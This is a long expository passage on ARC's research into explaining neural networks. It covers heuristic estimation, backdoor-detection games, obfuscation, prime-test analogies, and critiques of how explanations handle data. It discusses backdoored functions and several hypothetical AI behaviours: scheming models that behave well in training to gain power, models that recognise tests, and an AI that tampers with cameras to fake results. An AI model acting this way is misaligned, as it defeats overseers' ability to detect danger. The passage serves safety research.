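where $\mathrm{He}_d$ is the Hermite polynomial of degree $d$. For ReLU, the first few coefficients are $c_0 = 0.399$, $c_1 = 0.5$, $c_2 = 0.399$ and $c_3 = 0$. A standard identity converts a Hermite polynomial of $w_i \cdot x$ into Hermite polynomials of the separate inputs, with coefficients that are products of the entries of $w_i$. If $w_i^{\otimes d}$ is the table of all products of $d$ entries of $w_i$, then adding up the hidden neurons gives

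$$S_d = c_d \sum_{i=1}^{n_1} v_i\, w_i^{\otimes d}.$$

The trained weights enter this formula only as multipliers. If a gradient step changes $v$ by $\Delta v$, the tables change by

$$\Delta S_d = c_d \sum_{i=1}^{n_1} \Delta v_i\, w_i^{\otimes d}.$$

This is an exact inductive step for a simple case, because it turns a correct explanation of the old network into a correct explanation of the new one. With ReLU, requiring $w_i$ to have length 1 doesn't limit what the network can compute. Doubling $w_i$ doubles the neuron's output, so we can multiply $v_i$ by the length of $w_i$ instead.

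The tiny network from earlier has this form, with $w_1 = (1, 0)$, $w_2 = (0, 1)$ and $v = (1, -1)$. Its first two tables are

$$S_1 = (0.5,\,-0.5), \qquad S_2 = \begin{pmatrix}0.399 & 0\\ 0 & -0.399\end{pmatrix}.$$

To compute the variance of $f$, we sum the squared entries of each degree-$d$ table, divide by $d!$, and add the results for all degrees from 1 up. Degree 1 contributes 0.5, degree 2 contributes 0.159, degree 3 contributes nothing, and degree 4 contributes 0.013. The total through degree 4 is 0.672, close to the true variance of 0.682. If a gradient step then raises $v_1$ to 1.1, we can update the tables without running the network. The first entry of $S_1$ becomes 0.55 and the first entry of $S_2$ becomes 0.439.

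The tables grow quickly with the degree. With 100 inputs, $S_2$ has 5,050 distinct entries, $S_3$ has 171,700 and $S_4$ has about 4.4 million. For a network with a million hidden neurons, the first three tables therefore fit in advice no longer than its list of trained weights. ARC says every table the estimator needs will fit, as long as sampling with the same budget would use fewer runs than there are hidden neurons.

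### What watching the training adds

The formula for $S_d$ contains only the first-layer weights and the current value of $v$. Anyone who has the finished network can therefore fill in the tables, and a record of the training run adds no information for this network.

It doesn't save much computation either. Filling in $S_d$ takes about $n_1 n_0^d$ multiplications, as much as running the network $n_0^{d-1}$ times. With 100 inputs and degree 3, that is about 10,000 runs, fewer than even modest training uses. Updating the table after every gradient step would repeat that work, so adding up the changes in $v$ and filling in the table once at the end takes less computation.

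The example therefore supports one part of ARC's plan, that an estimator could use a learned explanation about as large as the network. But it offers no evidence that watching training makes explanations easier to find. Training the first layer too wouldn't change this by itself, since the formula holds for any first-layer weights of length 1. Watching training could matter in deeper networks, which have no such simple formula, or when the complete tables are too large and someone has to choose which parts to keep.

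The example also doesn't fit the matching sampling principle, which requires the advice to be ready before the context is drawn. ARC treats the first-layer weights as the context in this problem, but the tables depend on those weights, so they couldn't be written in advance. The example fits better if both layers count as parameters and the random seed fixes the first layer.

### What ARC has not solved

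Having the tables isn't enough, because the estimator still has to calculate the cumulants of $f$ from them. Each cumulant is a sum over ways of connecting copies of the tables, multiplying their entries and adding up the results. For the third cumulant, one such connection joins three copies of $S_2$ in a triangle:

$$\sum_{i,j,k} (S_2)_{ij}\,(S_2)_{jk}\,(S_2)_{ki}.$$

The degree has no upper limit, so there are infinitely many connections. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the number of inputs, the estimator has time to add up enough of them by brute force. Otherwise it needs a way to tell early that a connection will contribute almost nothing and skip it. In *Competing with sampling*, ARC described the state of the work in November 2025 like this:

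| Part of the problem | Status |
|---|---|
| Using the tables as advice | Solved for a wide enough hidden layer |
| Learning the tables alongside gradient descent | Believed possible |
| Adding up the connections for an enormous hidden layer | Solved by brute force |
| Adding up the connections for a merely large hidden layer | Open, with substantial partial progress |
| Speed compared with sampling in practice | Not yet tested |

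ARC thought the last comparison could go either way. The algorithm would probably be complex and slow, but it would be designed to match sampling on the worst possible $v$, so it might do better on a typical one.

In May 2026, Wu and colleagues called learned MLPs "a key challenge" and thought handling them would probably require access to the training trajectory. A month later, Winer said that ARC didn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of turning structure into advice.

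### Treating trained weights as a typical draw

The Hermite tables work for one architecture. For trained networks in general, ARC suggests that the advice could describe a new probability distribution from which the trained weights look like a typical random draw. The estimator could then adapt its existing methods for random networks to this distribution. Wu and colleagues compare this to splitting an object into a structured part and a random part, a theme in the mathematician Terence Tao's work.

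Suppose training leaves a 1,000 by 1,000 grid of weights that is random except for one strong pattern. The pattern shifts each weight by the product of a number for its row and a number for its column. The advice would be these 2,000 numbers and the size of the remaining noise. The estimator would follow the pattern exactly and use cumulants for the noise. The advice also compresses the weights, because a program can store each one as a small correction to the pattern.

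ARC has had some success with a simpler problem of this kind, which is to find how often a random direction lies on the correct side of each of several random planes through the origin. This is the same as finding how often a one-layer ReLU network outputs only zeros. ARC solved the problem for planes drawn evenly from all directions and believes it can also handle planes whose distribution has a single preferred direction, much like the single pattern above. It had no general solution for other bell-shaped distributions and listed planes chosen by training as an open question.

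A good compression has to be fast to unpack as well as short. In his June 2026 post for ARC, Winer gives the example of AlphaZero, a network that learned board games without human training data. In principle, the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed completely describe AlphaZero. But recovering the network from them means repeating the whole training run, which takes too long for an estimator. Winer suggests that the advice might have to be a series of programs, each longer than the last but quicker to run.

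The compression also has to be found. In *Competing with sampling*, ARC said it was unclear whether an algorithm could find it in the time training takes, but that the question was worth exploring.

To illustrate ARC's doubt about one-way functions, suppose a network first applies such a function to its weights, and its later layers depend only on the result. Training tries about a trillion random settings of the weights and keeps one whose result begins with 40 zeros. The zeros could greatly affect what the network does, but the weights still look random.

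In principle, the zeros make the weights about 40 bits easier to describe, since only one setting in a trillion produces them. But a program that used this shorter description would have to search for the right setting, which could take another trillion tries. A fast compression of the weights therefore can't use the zeros, and an estimator that relied on such a compression would treat the result of the one-way function as random. ARC suggests compressing that result instead of the weights. The explaining algorithm would then need to know which of the network's many intermediate results to compress, and ARC has no general method for choosing.

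## Structures that may be cheap to make and costly to explain

Cryptographers can hide one step of a calculation behind a one-way function, and they can also scramble an entire program. Scrambling a program takes far less computation than unscrambling it. If training could scramble a network in the same way, finding an explanation could take vastly more compute than finding the network.

### Scrambled programs

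An obfuscator takes a program and returns a scrambled version with the same outputs. The strongest kind that cryptographers believe possible for all programs is indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). If an iO obfuscator scrambles one of two equally long programs that always give the same outputs, such as one that calculates $(x+1)^2$ and one that calculates $x^2+2x+1$, no efficient observer can tell which one it scrambled. In 2021, Jain, Lin and Sahai showed how to build an efficient iO obfuscator from well-studied assumptions.

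This guarantee is slightly narrower than the usual summary, that scrambled code reveals nothing but its outputs. Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that no obfuscator can achieve the broader guarantee for every program.

The narrower guarantee is still enough to prevent analysis of finished weights in the worst case. Suppose two networks always predict the same camera pictures but calculate them differently. If an efficient method could determine from the scrambled weights how a network calculates its predictions, it could tell the two networks apart, which iO rules out. But the two networks have the same average output, so this argument doesn't prevent estimating an average. A stronger result concerns networks that behave differently on a single input.

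### A game about backdoors

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied when a defender can catch a backdoor at the moment it activates. They set up a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an ordinary function $f$ from some class of allowed functions. Outputs are 0 or 1.
2. Chance picks a trigger $x^*$ from the distribution.
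3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must differ from $f$ on the trigger, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, along with a complete description of the function, and has to say which it is.

The defender has a chance because the trigger is assumed to be random. If attackers knew the trigger before choosing $f$, they could start with a function that already had a backdoor at that trigger and move the backdoor somewhere else. The defender would then see the same kind of pair in both cases.

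With unlimited computation, the defender's success depends on the VC dimension $d$ of the class, the largest number of inputs on which its functions can produce every possible pattern of outputs. The highest guaranteed probability of winning is

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right),$$

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". If $d$ is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, the defender fails about 0.1 percent of the time, give or take that factor. To win, the defender learns a fresh function from a sample of outputs small enough that it probably misses the altered inputs. The fresh function predicts the output on the suspicious input. The defender repeats this with new samples, takes a majority vote, and raises the alarm if the vote disagrees with the actual output.

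This takes exponential time in general. Christiano and colleagues proved that an efficient defense exists for any class that an algorithm can learn efficiently from examples, as long as ε is small enough. But they also proved that the class of all reasonably small circuits has no efficient defense, assuming that one-way functions and efficient iO exist.

In that proof, $f$ is a scrambled program that uses a secret key $K$ to output a random-looking bit for every input. Once the attacker knows the trigger, they "puncture" the key at that input. The punctured key gives the same bits for all other inputs, but nobody who has only this key can distinguish the trigger's original bit from a coin flip. The attacker then writes a program that uses the punctured key and outputs the opposite bit on the trigger, and scrambles it. Because the scrambling hides the puncture and the punctured key doesn't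 reveal the correct bit, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing.

A defender with unlimited time would win this same game, so the finished program contains the information, but extracting it takes too much computation.

Some defenses use the mechanism directly. A decision tree applies yes-or-no tests to its input until it reaches a leaf that gives the answer. If all inputs are equally likely and the tree has 1,000 leaves, fewer than one input in a million reaches a leaf more than 30 tests deep. If a backdoor affects fewer than one input in $2^{60}$, its trigger almost always reaches a leaf deeper than that. The defender only has to check the depth, which takes no longer than running the tree once.

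Logical formulas are harder. Thomas Read found a backdoored formula that gives the wrong output on only one input, even though every pattern that reaches any gate on that input is common. A defender who looked for unusual activity at single gates would miss the backdoor.

### Watching the structure form

In his overview for ARC, Winer proposes to deal with obfuscation by recording structure as training adds it. The record would include rules of thumb for the board game Go and scientific facts the model learned, such as that certain chemicals improve refrigerators but damage the ozone layer. He thinks an explainer could probably get all of these from the training process, though not from a finished model.

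The backdoor proof contains a small version of this argument. A defender who had kept the original key $K$ could calculate the correct bit for any input and compare it with the program's output, and the two would differ only at the trigger. Christiano and colleagues use this as an analogy for access to training, which might give a defender enough information to see through the obfuscation. The analogy is imperfect because anyone who finds $K$ in the record of the attack would immediately know how to use it, while the important steps in a record of training are hard to find among billions of small adjustments.

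Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like their construction. Gradient descent changes a network to lower its loss, and scrambling the network doesn't lower the loss because it leaves the outputs unchanged. They find it much more plausible that a trained network could be obfuscated in an informal sense, which is roughly the problem people already face when they try to reverse-engineer networks.

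Gradient descent could favor networks that hide things if the loss also depended on what an inspector found. ARC's plan ends with a loss of this kind, because developers would train the network to lower its estimated chance of catastrophe. A network that concealed a dangerous mechanism from the estimator would score as well as one that didn't have it. Winer therefore wants an estimator that stays accurate even when training favors networks that fool it, and he thinks this requires watching the training. The explainer would then have access to the steps that hide a mechanism as well as the steps that build it.

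But a record of training can't reveal structure that was never visible during training. Someone who watches a random 600-digit number being drawn learns nothing about its prime factors. If a network's behavior depended on the factors of a number that training had picked up by chance, the record would be no more help than the finished weights. Nobody has shown that gradient descent builds anything like this, but the train-and-explain conjecture covers every training algorithm, including contrived ones.

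### Starting from an old model

A more ordinary threat to the plan is that the explainer may be ready too late. Companies usually train a large base model once and then adapt it many times with shorter rounds of training, called fine-tuning. As Matolcsi feared, they might keep fine-tuning a base model that nobody had explained.

The record of fine-tuning could then omit the mechanism that needs explaining. Suppose the base model had already learned to recognize when people are testing it, and fine-tuning only connected that ability to its behavior. The explainer would have a record of the small new connection but no information about how the model recognizes tests. If someone had deliberately scrambled the base model before releasing it, the worst case from cryptography would apply again.

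The developer could replay the original training if someone had kept the data, the code and every random choice. If fine-tuning took 1 percent of the original run's compute, the replay alone would take a hundred times as much compute as the fine-tuning. An exact replay may also be impossible, because large runs spread arithmetic over many processors, and small differences in rounding can add up. Copies of the model saved along the way would help, but the model can change a lot between one copy and the next, and Christiano's argument about how much compute the search takes depends on each change to the explanation being small.

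The formal conjecture doesn't solve this problem, because it allows a different explaining algorithm for each training algorithm. If the training algorithm starts from a particular old model, the explaining algorithm could have a complete explanation of that model built in. The conjecture could therefore be true for fine-tuning even if nobody had any way to write the explaining algorithm.

If ARC's method worked for new models, a company could get around the problem by training one new base model with an explainer running from the start. Every later version could inherit that explanation, so the company would pay the large cost only once, though it would still have to give up its old model.

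### Numbers that pass for primes

Cryptographers hide structure on purpose. In the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, Christiano describes his best candidate for structure that is hidden without anyone intending it. The candidate comes from number theory and involves the Fermat test, a quick way to check whether a large number $n$ is prime. The tester picks a random smaller number $a$, calculates $a^n$, and divides by $n$. If the remainder is $a$, $n$ passes.

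Every prime passes. For example, $2^5 = 32$ leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. Most other numbers fail for most choices of $a$, but a few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every $a$. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because it has no repeated prime factor and subtracting 1 from each prime factor gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560. A number can therefore pass for every $a$ either because it is prime or because its factors happen to meet these conditions.

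Carmichael numbers are so rare that random testing would hardly ever find one. There are 43 below a million, compared with 78,498 primes. But a search can select for them. For example, if someone asked a program for a number above 3 that is divisible by 3 and passes the Fermat test, every answer would be a Carmichael number.

Christiano worries that the same thing could happen with the camera. Predicted smiles might almost always come from people who are safe, but if real safety were hard to achieve, a planner that searched many actions for one with a predicted smile might select one that tampers with the camera. The model could not distinguish smiles caused by safety from smiles caused by tampering.

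For primes, mathematicians have tests that tell the two causes apart. The Rabin-Miller test strengthens the Fermat test by also checking intermediate steps. For example, dividing $2^{560}$ by 561 leaves a remainder of 1, as it would if 561 were prime. The test then halves the exponent repeatedly, and the remainder is still 1 for $2^{280}$ but 67 for $2^{140}$. The square of 67 leaves a remainder of 1, so 67 is a square root of 1 modulo 561. If 561 were prime, the only such square roots would be 1 and −1, so 561 must be composite.

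Christiano asks whether a program could have found a test like this automatically, starting from the Fermat test and without number theory built in. He wants a description of the stronger test that takes fewer extra parameters than the Fermat test itself, for instance by marking parts of the Fermat test and adding "randomize these parts". A search could then find the stronger test about as fast as it found the Fermat test.

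Randomizing does work for a simpler problem. The determinant of a two-by-two grid with rows $(p, q)$ and $(r, s)$ is $ps - qr$. It is zero for the rows (2, 3) and (4, 6) because the two products are both 12 and cancel, and for (2, 0) and (4, 0) because both products contain a zero. A program can tell these cases apart without any insight into the particular numbers by replacing every nonzero entry with a new random number. The first determinant almost certainly becomes nonzero, while the second stays at zero.

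Nobody has found such a recipe for the Fermat test. Christiano thinks one is most plausible for the randomized AKS test, which repeats the Fermat calculation with the algebraic expression $a + X$ in place of the number $a$. But the history is discouraging, because Fermat stated the underlying theorem in 1640 and mathematicians only found fast, reliable ways to separate primes from Carmichael numbers in the 1970s. An automatic method would have to reproduce that advance without using any facts about numbers.

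Christiano knew of no two clearly different mechanisms that every known efficient method fails to distinguish. He took this as only weak evidence that different mechanisms can always be distinguished, because nobody had defined "different mechanisms" precisely enough to make a search for counterexamples convincing. He gave about a 20 percent chance that some formal version of the claim is both true and strong enough to rule out camera tampering.

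### Why perfect labels might not help

In his 2022 post for ARC on the tractability of explanations, Christiano points out that training a classifier to tell "safe" predicted outcomes from "tampered with" ones assumes that an efficient classifier exists. He calls this assumption "tractability of discrimination". If it is false, collecting better data won't avoid the problem, because gradient descent couldn't find such a classifier even if people could correctly label a million outcomes.

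An efficient classifier may also exist that no one can find. Suppose someone scrambles a program that outputs 1 if either of two conditions holds. The key that unscrambles the program gives a short and fast way to tell which condition held, but someone with only labeled examples could search forever without finding the key.

Failure here would affect much more than ARC's plan. Training a model to answer questions honestly would not work, because the model couldn't calculate the honest answer. Other forms of interpretability would fail for the same reason. Christiano resists the argument that a model which can't tell safety from tampering isn't misaligned because it doesn't know it is doing anything wrong. In his view, such a model could still take skillful actions that disempower people. As a fallback, he suggests protecting the sensors so well that tampering is harder than doing the intended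 task, but he finds relying on this frightening.

The primality example is less of a problem for ARC's current focus on estimating averages. About one in 230 hundred-digit numbers is prime, so about one in 230 passes the Fermat test. An estimator can get this figure from the density of primes without being able to recognize a Carmichael number. But the same estimator would be badly wrong about numbers that a search had selected for being divisible by 3. Capable AI systems do a lot of selecting, so ARC will eventually have to address the problem.

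### The record of explained coincidences

Nobody has found a proven counterexample in cryptography or number theory. Christiano's positive case is based on past attempts to find explanations. In *Returning to ARC*, he imagines running a computer experiment and getting a surprising result, such as simulated billiard balls collecting on one side of the table, or a search method working 99 percent of the time when it should work 1 percent of the time. He writes that in essentially every such case, people have eventually understood what was going on well enough for their analysis to match the result.

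The mathematician Timothy Gowers calls the general idea the no-coincidence principle. By this principle, any "apparently outrageous coincidence" in mathematics has a reason. For example, if 11 percent of pi's digits were 3s, there would be a reason, as the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* notes. Eric Neyman's *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) restates the principle for circuits: if a circuit behaves surprisingly, a short deductive argument explains why.

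As Hilton stresses, the reason doesn't have to be a proof. His example is Chebyshev's bias. As you count upward, primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 usually outnumber those that leave a remainder of 1. Up to 100, the counts are 13 and 11. The heuristic reason is that the two groups tend to balance if you also count the squares of primes at half weight. Squares of odd primes leave a remainder of 1, so the primes that leave 1 tend to be slightly fewer. Mathematicians accepted this explanation without an unconditional proof.

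### Hadamard matrices

The Hadamard conjecture is an awkward case for the record. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of plus and minus signs in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. Here is one of order 4, meaning that it has four rows:

```
+ + + +
+ - + -
+ + - -
+ - - +
```

Above order 2, these grids can exist only when the order is a multiple of 4, and the conjecture is that one exists for every such order.

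A simple estimate makes this look like a very unlikely coincidence. Two random rows of 668 signs agree in exactly half of their positions about 3 percent of the time, and a grid of order 668 has 222,778 pairs of rows. If we treat the pairs as independent, the expected number of Hadamard matrices among all grids of this order is about $2^{-670{,}000}$.

In August 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a Hadamard matrix of order 668, which had been the smallest unsettled case for two decades. *New Hadamard matrices* (Nechita, 2026) reports that Alpöge and two colleagues, working with Claude, found matrices for every remaining unsettled order up to 2,000. Anyone can check the result with about 20 lines of code. But the announcement didn't explain how they found the matrices, and Nechita writes that people learn almost nothing from a giant grid of signs by itself.

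A better heuristic argument explains why order 668 should be possible. A standard recipe builds such a grid from four lists of 167 signs, as long as 83 particular sums all equal zero. Each sum does so about 6 percent of the time. If they are roughly independent, the expected number of solutions is

$$2^{668} \times 0.062^{83} \approx 10^{100}.$$

Solutions should therefore be plentiful, though only about one choice in $10^{100}$ works. Here the explanation is much easier to find than the object.

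The same argument doesn't support the whole conjecture. The constraints tighten as the order grows, and beyond an order of roughly 170,000 this count predicts no solutions. Other recipes give Hadamard matrices of many larger orders, including $p + 1$ whenever $p$ is a prime one less than a multiple of 4. But no known argument covers every multiple of 4, and no proof or disproof of the general conjecture had been publicly reported by early December 2026.

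If the no-coincidence principle holds, either someone will find a further reason for the conjecture or the conjecture is false at some enormous order. The conjecture would be a counterexample to the principle only if it were true for no reason. After more than a century of work, mathematicians still don't know which is the case, so the record of successful explanations has at least one large gap.

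### Is the record a biased sample?

The record also leaves out anything people never noticed. *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons* (2024) describes mathematicians as exploring the space of valid proofs with tools from cultural evolution, such as argument and explanation. With these tools, they have reached strange results far beyond anything in cultural history, which supports Christiano's optimism. But mathematicians also use these tools to choose their problems. A pattern whose shortest explanation ran to a billion pages might look like noise to everyone who saw it, so nobody would count it as a failure to explain something.

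Belief in the principle that every coincidence has a reason may also make the principle's record look better. Doron Zeilberger, in *Opinion 90*, calls it an unproved and unprovable belief that most mathematicians take for granted. People who hold it can always count an unexplained coincidence as one that hasn't been explained yet, rather than as a counterexample.

Finding explanations "eventually" is not enough for ARC, which needs explanations that take about as much work as the discovery. In the case of the Fermat test, the wait lasted more than three centuries. Few people worked on the problem for most of that time, so the length of the wait doesn't measure the effort involved, and the record establishes little about how the work of explaining compares with the work of discovering. Christiano's evidence that explanations exist is much better than his evidence that they are easy to find.

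Christiano acknowledges that machine learning is the exception to the record. Researchers can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves a given kind of math problem, but nobody can predict the rate by analyzing how the model works. He attributes this to the model's size and expects the same principles to apply. AlgZoo tests that view on networks so small that size would be a poor explanation for failing to understand them. Their structures come from gradient descent, so they don't share the bias toward things people can notice and understand. ARC has explained only the smallest of these networks.

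## Models trained on real text: what should the explanation explain?

The AlgZoo networks take random numbers drawn from a bell curve as input, so someone could in principle deduce their accuracy mathematically from the weights. But a language model is trained on text that people wrote. How well it predicts that text depends on both its weights and what people tend to write, and analyzing the weights can't explain why people write as they do.

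David Matolcsi, the former researcher whose critical posts ARC recommended, thought this was where the plan was most likely to fail. He left because he had become very skeptical of the plan, but ARC still supported him in writing the posts. He warns that he never fully understood the views of Christiano and Mark Xu, who had the fullest picture of the plan, so some of his objections may have answers he missed.

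### Facts with no cause inside the network

GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, continues the word "Barack" with "Obama" because it learned from text in which the second word usually follows the first. Matolcsi calls such a fact an empirical regularity. An explanation of the network has to take it as given. One could trace the regularity back to the 2008 election, the economic conditions behind the result, and eventually the Big Bang, but none of that history is inside the network.

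A made-up calculation shows how the two parts combine. Suppose "Obama" follows "Barack" a fraction $p$ of the time, and the network gives it probability $q$. If we treat every other continuation as a single alternative, the network's average loss at this point, in bits, is

$$-p\log_2 q-(1-p)\log_2(1-q).$$

If $p$ and $q$ are both 0.95, the loss is 0.29 bits. If $q$ were 0.5, the loss would be 1 bit. Analyzing the weights can explain why $q$ is 0.95, but $p$ has to come from the data.

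An explanation that may contain some brute facts needs a rule for which ones to allow. Matolcsi worries about a model that behaves nicely in every test in which someone asks it to. A model that was only pretending would produce the same test results, so accepting them as a brute fact would defeat the purpose of the research. The rule therefore has to draw a line somewhere between the "Obama" example, which can remain a brute fact, and good behavior, which needs an explanation.

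### Apples, the Moon and a limited budget

In 2025 ARC planned to let capacity allocation determine what the explanation would cover, rather than draw a sharp line. The loss function that scored explanations would direct a limited budget, set as a percentage of the model's training compute, first toward whatever was important and easy to explain. ARC hoped the explanation would cover everything that could hide deception before the budget ran out.

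Matolcsi pointed out that this places heavy demands on the scoring. The search must not score better by looking for a reason why "Obama" follows "Barack". But if a model is nice in tests because it wants power and because pretending to be nice helps it get power, the search must be able to find those two reasons easily and score better when it does.

He doubted that any score could do both, and gave an example in which a sensible one fails. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, and uses both facts, but hasn't learned the theory that connects them. By most standards, an explanation that derives both facts from gravity is better than one that lists them separately. A score that rewards depth could therefore lead the explainer to use its compute rediscovering Newton's theory, even though the model never used that theory. This could take unlimited compute,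 because the world is full of facts with undiscovered causes, and the explainer might run out before it reached anything related to deception.

It might seem enough to tell the explainer to ignore facts about the world and study only how the model thinks. Matolcsi had three objections:

- The two are probably hard to separate inside a network.
- Some of the model's beliefs about the world matter for safety. If a model is waiting for a particular signal before it turns on its developers, the developers need to understand how likely the model thinks the signal is.
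- A model's own thinking may be full of patterns whose causes it hasn't learned, as human psychology is, so the explainer could waste its budget there too.

The explainer could instead be limited to reasons that the model itself has learned. Matolcsi suspected that this treats the model too much like a person. For the small networks that find the second-largest number in a list, he thought it made no sense to ask what the network understands.

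### Gradient descent already makes such choices

One commenter replied that the same objections seem to rule out machine learning itself. A language model has too few parameters to memorize separately that apples fall, that pears fall, and so on for every object. It has to compress those facts into a general rule while memorizing "Obama" as a single fact. Developers set up the learning problem, and gradient descent makes these tradeoffs as it lowers the loss, without anyone specifying what to compress and what to memorize.

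The commenter hoped that a loss function for explanations could run in parallel with this process, so that the explainer would treat a fact as an axiom only if gradient descent did. A deceptive model's behavior follows from its aims and its beliefs about its situation, so acting deceptively is not an axiom for it. An explainer that tracked gradient descent closely enough would therefore have to represent those aims.

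Matolcsi wasn't persuaded. He could roughly explain the success of deep learning by a preference for simple hypotheses, updated on evidence, though he still found it surprising that this works in practice. But that preference doesn't rule out scheming, in which a model behaves well in training to gain power later, because an honest model and a scheming one can have equally low losses. The explainer would need to devote capacity to the scheming, even though it neither improves the model's performance nor simplifies the explanation, while ignoring countless other things that also do neither. He saw no way to build a score that would favor explaining the scheming over those other things.

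The commenter is right that people don't have to make every tradeoff by hand. But the argument doesn't guarantee that the explainer will find scheming unless the explainer accounts for everything that gradient descent built. In 2025 ARC was planning for an explainer that might run out of budget before then, and Matolcsi's answer applies to that plan.

### Working back from a catastrophe

ARC's other idea for directing the budget was to start from what people fear. Suppose developers have a catastrophe detector that is reliable but too slow to run on everything the model does. If it were fast, they could use it to block dangerous actions. ARC imagined building this slow detector from a weaker model that the developers trust, which might judge each action correctly if it had enough time to reason.

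The explainer would then treat the model and the detector as one long calculation and explain why it so rarely ends in "catastrophe". Tracing the detector's answer backward should identify the parts of the model that affect it. The explainer would use its budget on those parts and could leave gravity unexplained. Matolcsi reports that most of ARC's theoretical work in his last half year there assumed such a detector, mainly as a step toward a method that wouldn't need one.

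He agreed that this might make the problem easier in theory, but ARC had no concrete way to trace the answer back. His second post, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, considers an even simpler version, in which each question has a single safe answer. A slow trusted model $T$ calculates the answer, and a fast untrusted model $U$ has learned to give the same one. The aim is to detect when $U$ is about to give a different answer from $T$, without running $T$. ARC vaguely hoped to match parts of $U$ with parts of $T$ that do the same job.

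In Matolcsi's counterexample, $U$ is a strong chess network and $T$ is the minimax algorithm, which finds the best move by following every possible line of play to the end. They often choose the same move, but he couldn't imagine finding parts of the network that correspond to parts of the exhaustive search. He expected the same difficulty when one model answers at once and the other reasons at length. If the models can also search the web, their agreement depends on what is on the web, which is again an empirical regularity. So tracing back from the detector requires solving the problem that the detector was supposed to avoid.

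A reader suggested avoiding real data by having a generative network produce the inputs from random numbers and another network detect catastrophes. The chance of a catastrophe would then be a purely mathematical quantity. Matolcsi replied that this moves the problem to the generator, which someone has to train on real data. The explainer could then waste its budget explaining why the generator produces the inputs it does. The reader thought developers could explain the generator with little compute while training it, but agreed that this raises the original question again.

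### Before the dangerous behavior exists

The detector doesn't help during pretraining, the first stage of training, when a language model only learns to predict text. The model isn't yet guarding a vault or writing code, so it takes no harmful actions for the detector to find. But the explainer has to start during pretraining, or it will miss the structure that later behavior uses, as it would if it started with an old base model.

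In 2025, ARC proposed explaining why the model gets a low loss on text, then adapting that explanation once the model is given a task. Matolcsi agreed that because a little further training can adapt a pretrained model's abilities to almost any task, an explanation of those abilities might be just as adaptable. But he still found it daunting to explain everything a model can do before anyone had chosen a question about it.

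### Calculators, shops and hired guards

Many of an AI agent's successes have causes outside the agent. An agent that solves problems by running Python code succeeds partly because the Python interpreter works, and one that looks things up succeeds partly because of what other people have put online. ARC concluded that an explanation should contain as much about these outside causes as the model has learned, and that this would be enough to catch deception.

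Matolcsi couldn't see what such an explanation would explain. The model's real success rate depends on facts it hasn't learned. An explanation that leaves out those facts seems to explain only why the model's own predictions imply that it will succeed. ARC agreed that this was not the goal, but Matolcsi never understood how ARC would reconcile that with leaving the facts out.

People create a further difficulty because we explain much of what they do by their goals. Matolcsi expects to find food in a shop because its employees have the job of stocking the shelves and are fairly good at it, though he doesn't know where the food comes from or how it gets there. In a world full of people and other agents, there may be no other short explanation. He calls these explanations teleological because they explain an event by what somebody was trying to achieve.

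Explanations based on an agent's goals and competence become dangerous when the agent is the AI. Suppose an AI guards a diamond in a vault and the cameras keep showing the diamond. "The AI wants the cameras to show a diamond, and it is very competent" explains the pictures equally well whether the AI protects the diamond or steals it and fakes the pictures. The same problem arises if an explanation assumes that people the AI hires, or a second AI it builds, will do their jobs, because those jobs could be either protecting the diamond or faking the pictures.

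ARC's idea for telling tampering from honest work was to remove half of the AI's planned actions and predict the result. If the AI had planned to guard the diamond, a thief might now succeed, and every camera would show an empty vault. If it had planned to fake the pictures, one camera might show the diamond while another shows an empty vault. This works less well when the AI hires people, because without half of the hiring plan there may be no tampering at all. The test might work if it removed parts of the explanation instead, such as "the people will tamper with the second camera". But an honest guard's success also depends on facts like gravity staying constant, and Matolcsi didn't know whether the pictures would still agree with each other if the test removed that fact.

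A scheming model is a clearer case of the same problem. It might always do whatever helps it gain power in the long run. That goal would explain both why it behaves well in training and why it later turns on its developers, so under an explanation based on the goal, the betrayal would happen for the usual reason.

### ARC's first concession

An ARC researcher initially replied that the best case for the work was based on a more limited goal than the plan Matolcsi was criticizing. The researcher said that a formal framework for heuristic arguments would probably be useful for something if ARC could convincingly apply it to neural networks, much as a complete understanding of networks would be. Matolcsi asked for a use that didn't require dealing with empirical regularities.

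After discussing it with others, the researcher conceded that there was no realistic one, since any model capable enough to worry about will have learned from real data. The only candidate they had found, estimating the chance of a formally defined catastrophe on formally defined inputs, didn't seem compelling to them. The researcher still expected the problem to become much more concrete once ARC had a working notion of explanation, but now thought ARC should to some extent work on both in parallel.

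### The value of a queen

Christiano gave a more definite reply in 2026, after returning to ARC. He said that in Matolcsi's time the team had expected to treat some logical facts as brute facts too, such as a chess queen being worth nine pawns, and he called this scary. If an explainer may accept the value of a queen without a reason, it is hard to say why it shouldn't also accept that the model tells the truth.

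ARC no longer plans to accept either. The rules of chess are fixed and the weights of both players are available, so the chance that one player wins from a given position is a mathematical quantity. Christiano wants ARC to calculate, for example, that losing its queen makes a model 96.2 percent less likely to win against a particular opponent, and to calculate this more accurately than it could by playing out games. In a purely computational system like this, the explanation has to cover everything the model has learned, so that the estimator uses compute only for unstructured detail.

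Facts about the data are the exception, and ARC would learn them separately. One such fact might be that a calculator returns the right answer when the model types in an expression. ARC would represent these facts with the same flexible methods machine learning uses, trained to predict quantities the rest of the explanation needs. ARC would then take these facts as given and deduce the model's behavior from its weights.

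Christiano thinks good behavior won't be treated as a fact about the data, because ARC would prefer the simplest facts that suffice. A tiny set of parameters can record that "Obama" follows "Barack", but a complete statement of when model $M$ behaves well is about as complicated as $M$. In principle, the data could have come from somebody who drew inputs at random and threw out every one on which $M$ would have misbehaved. But stating this hypothesis requires describing $M$, and no reasonable learning method would choose it over a simpler account of the data.

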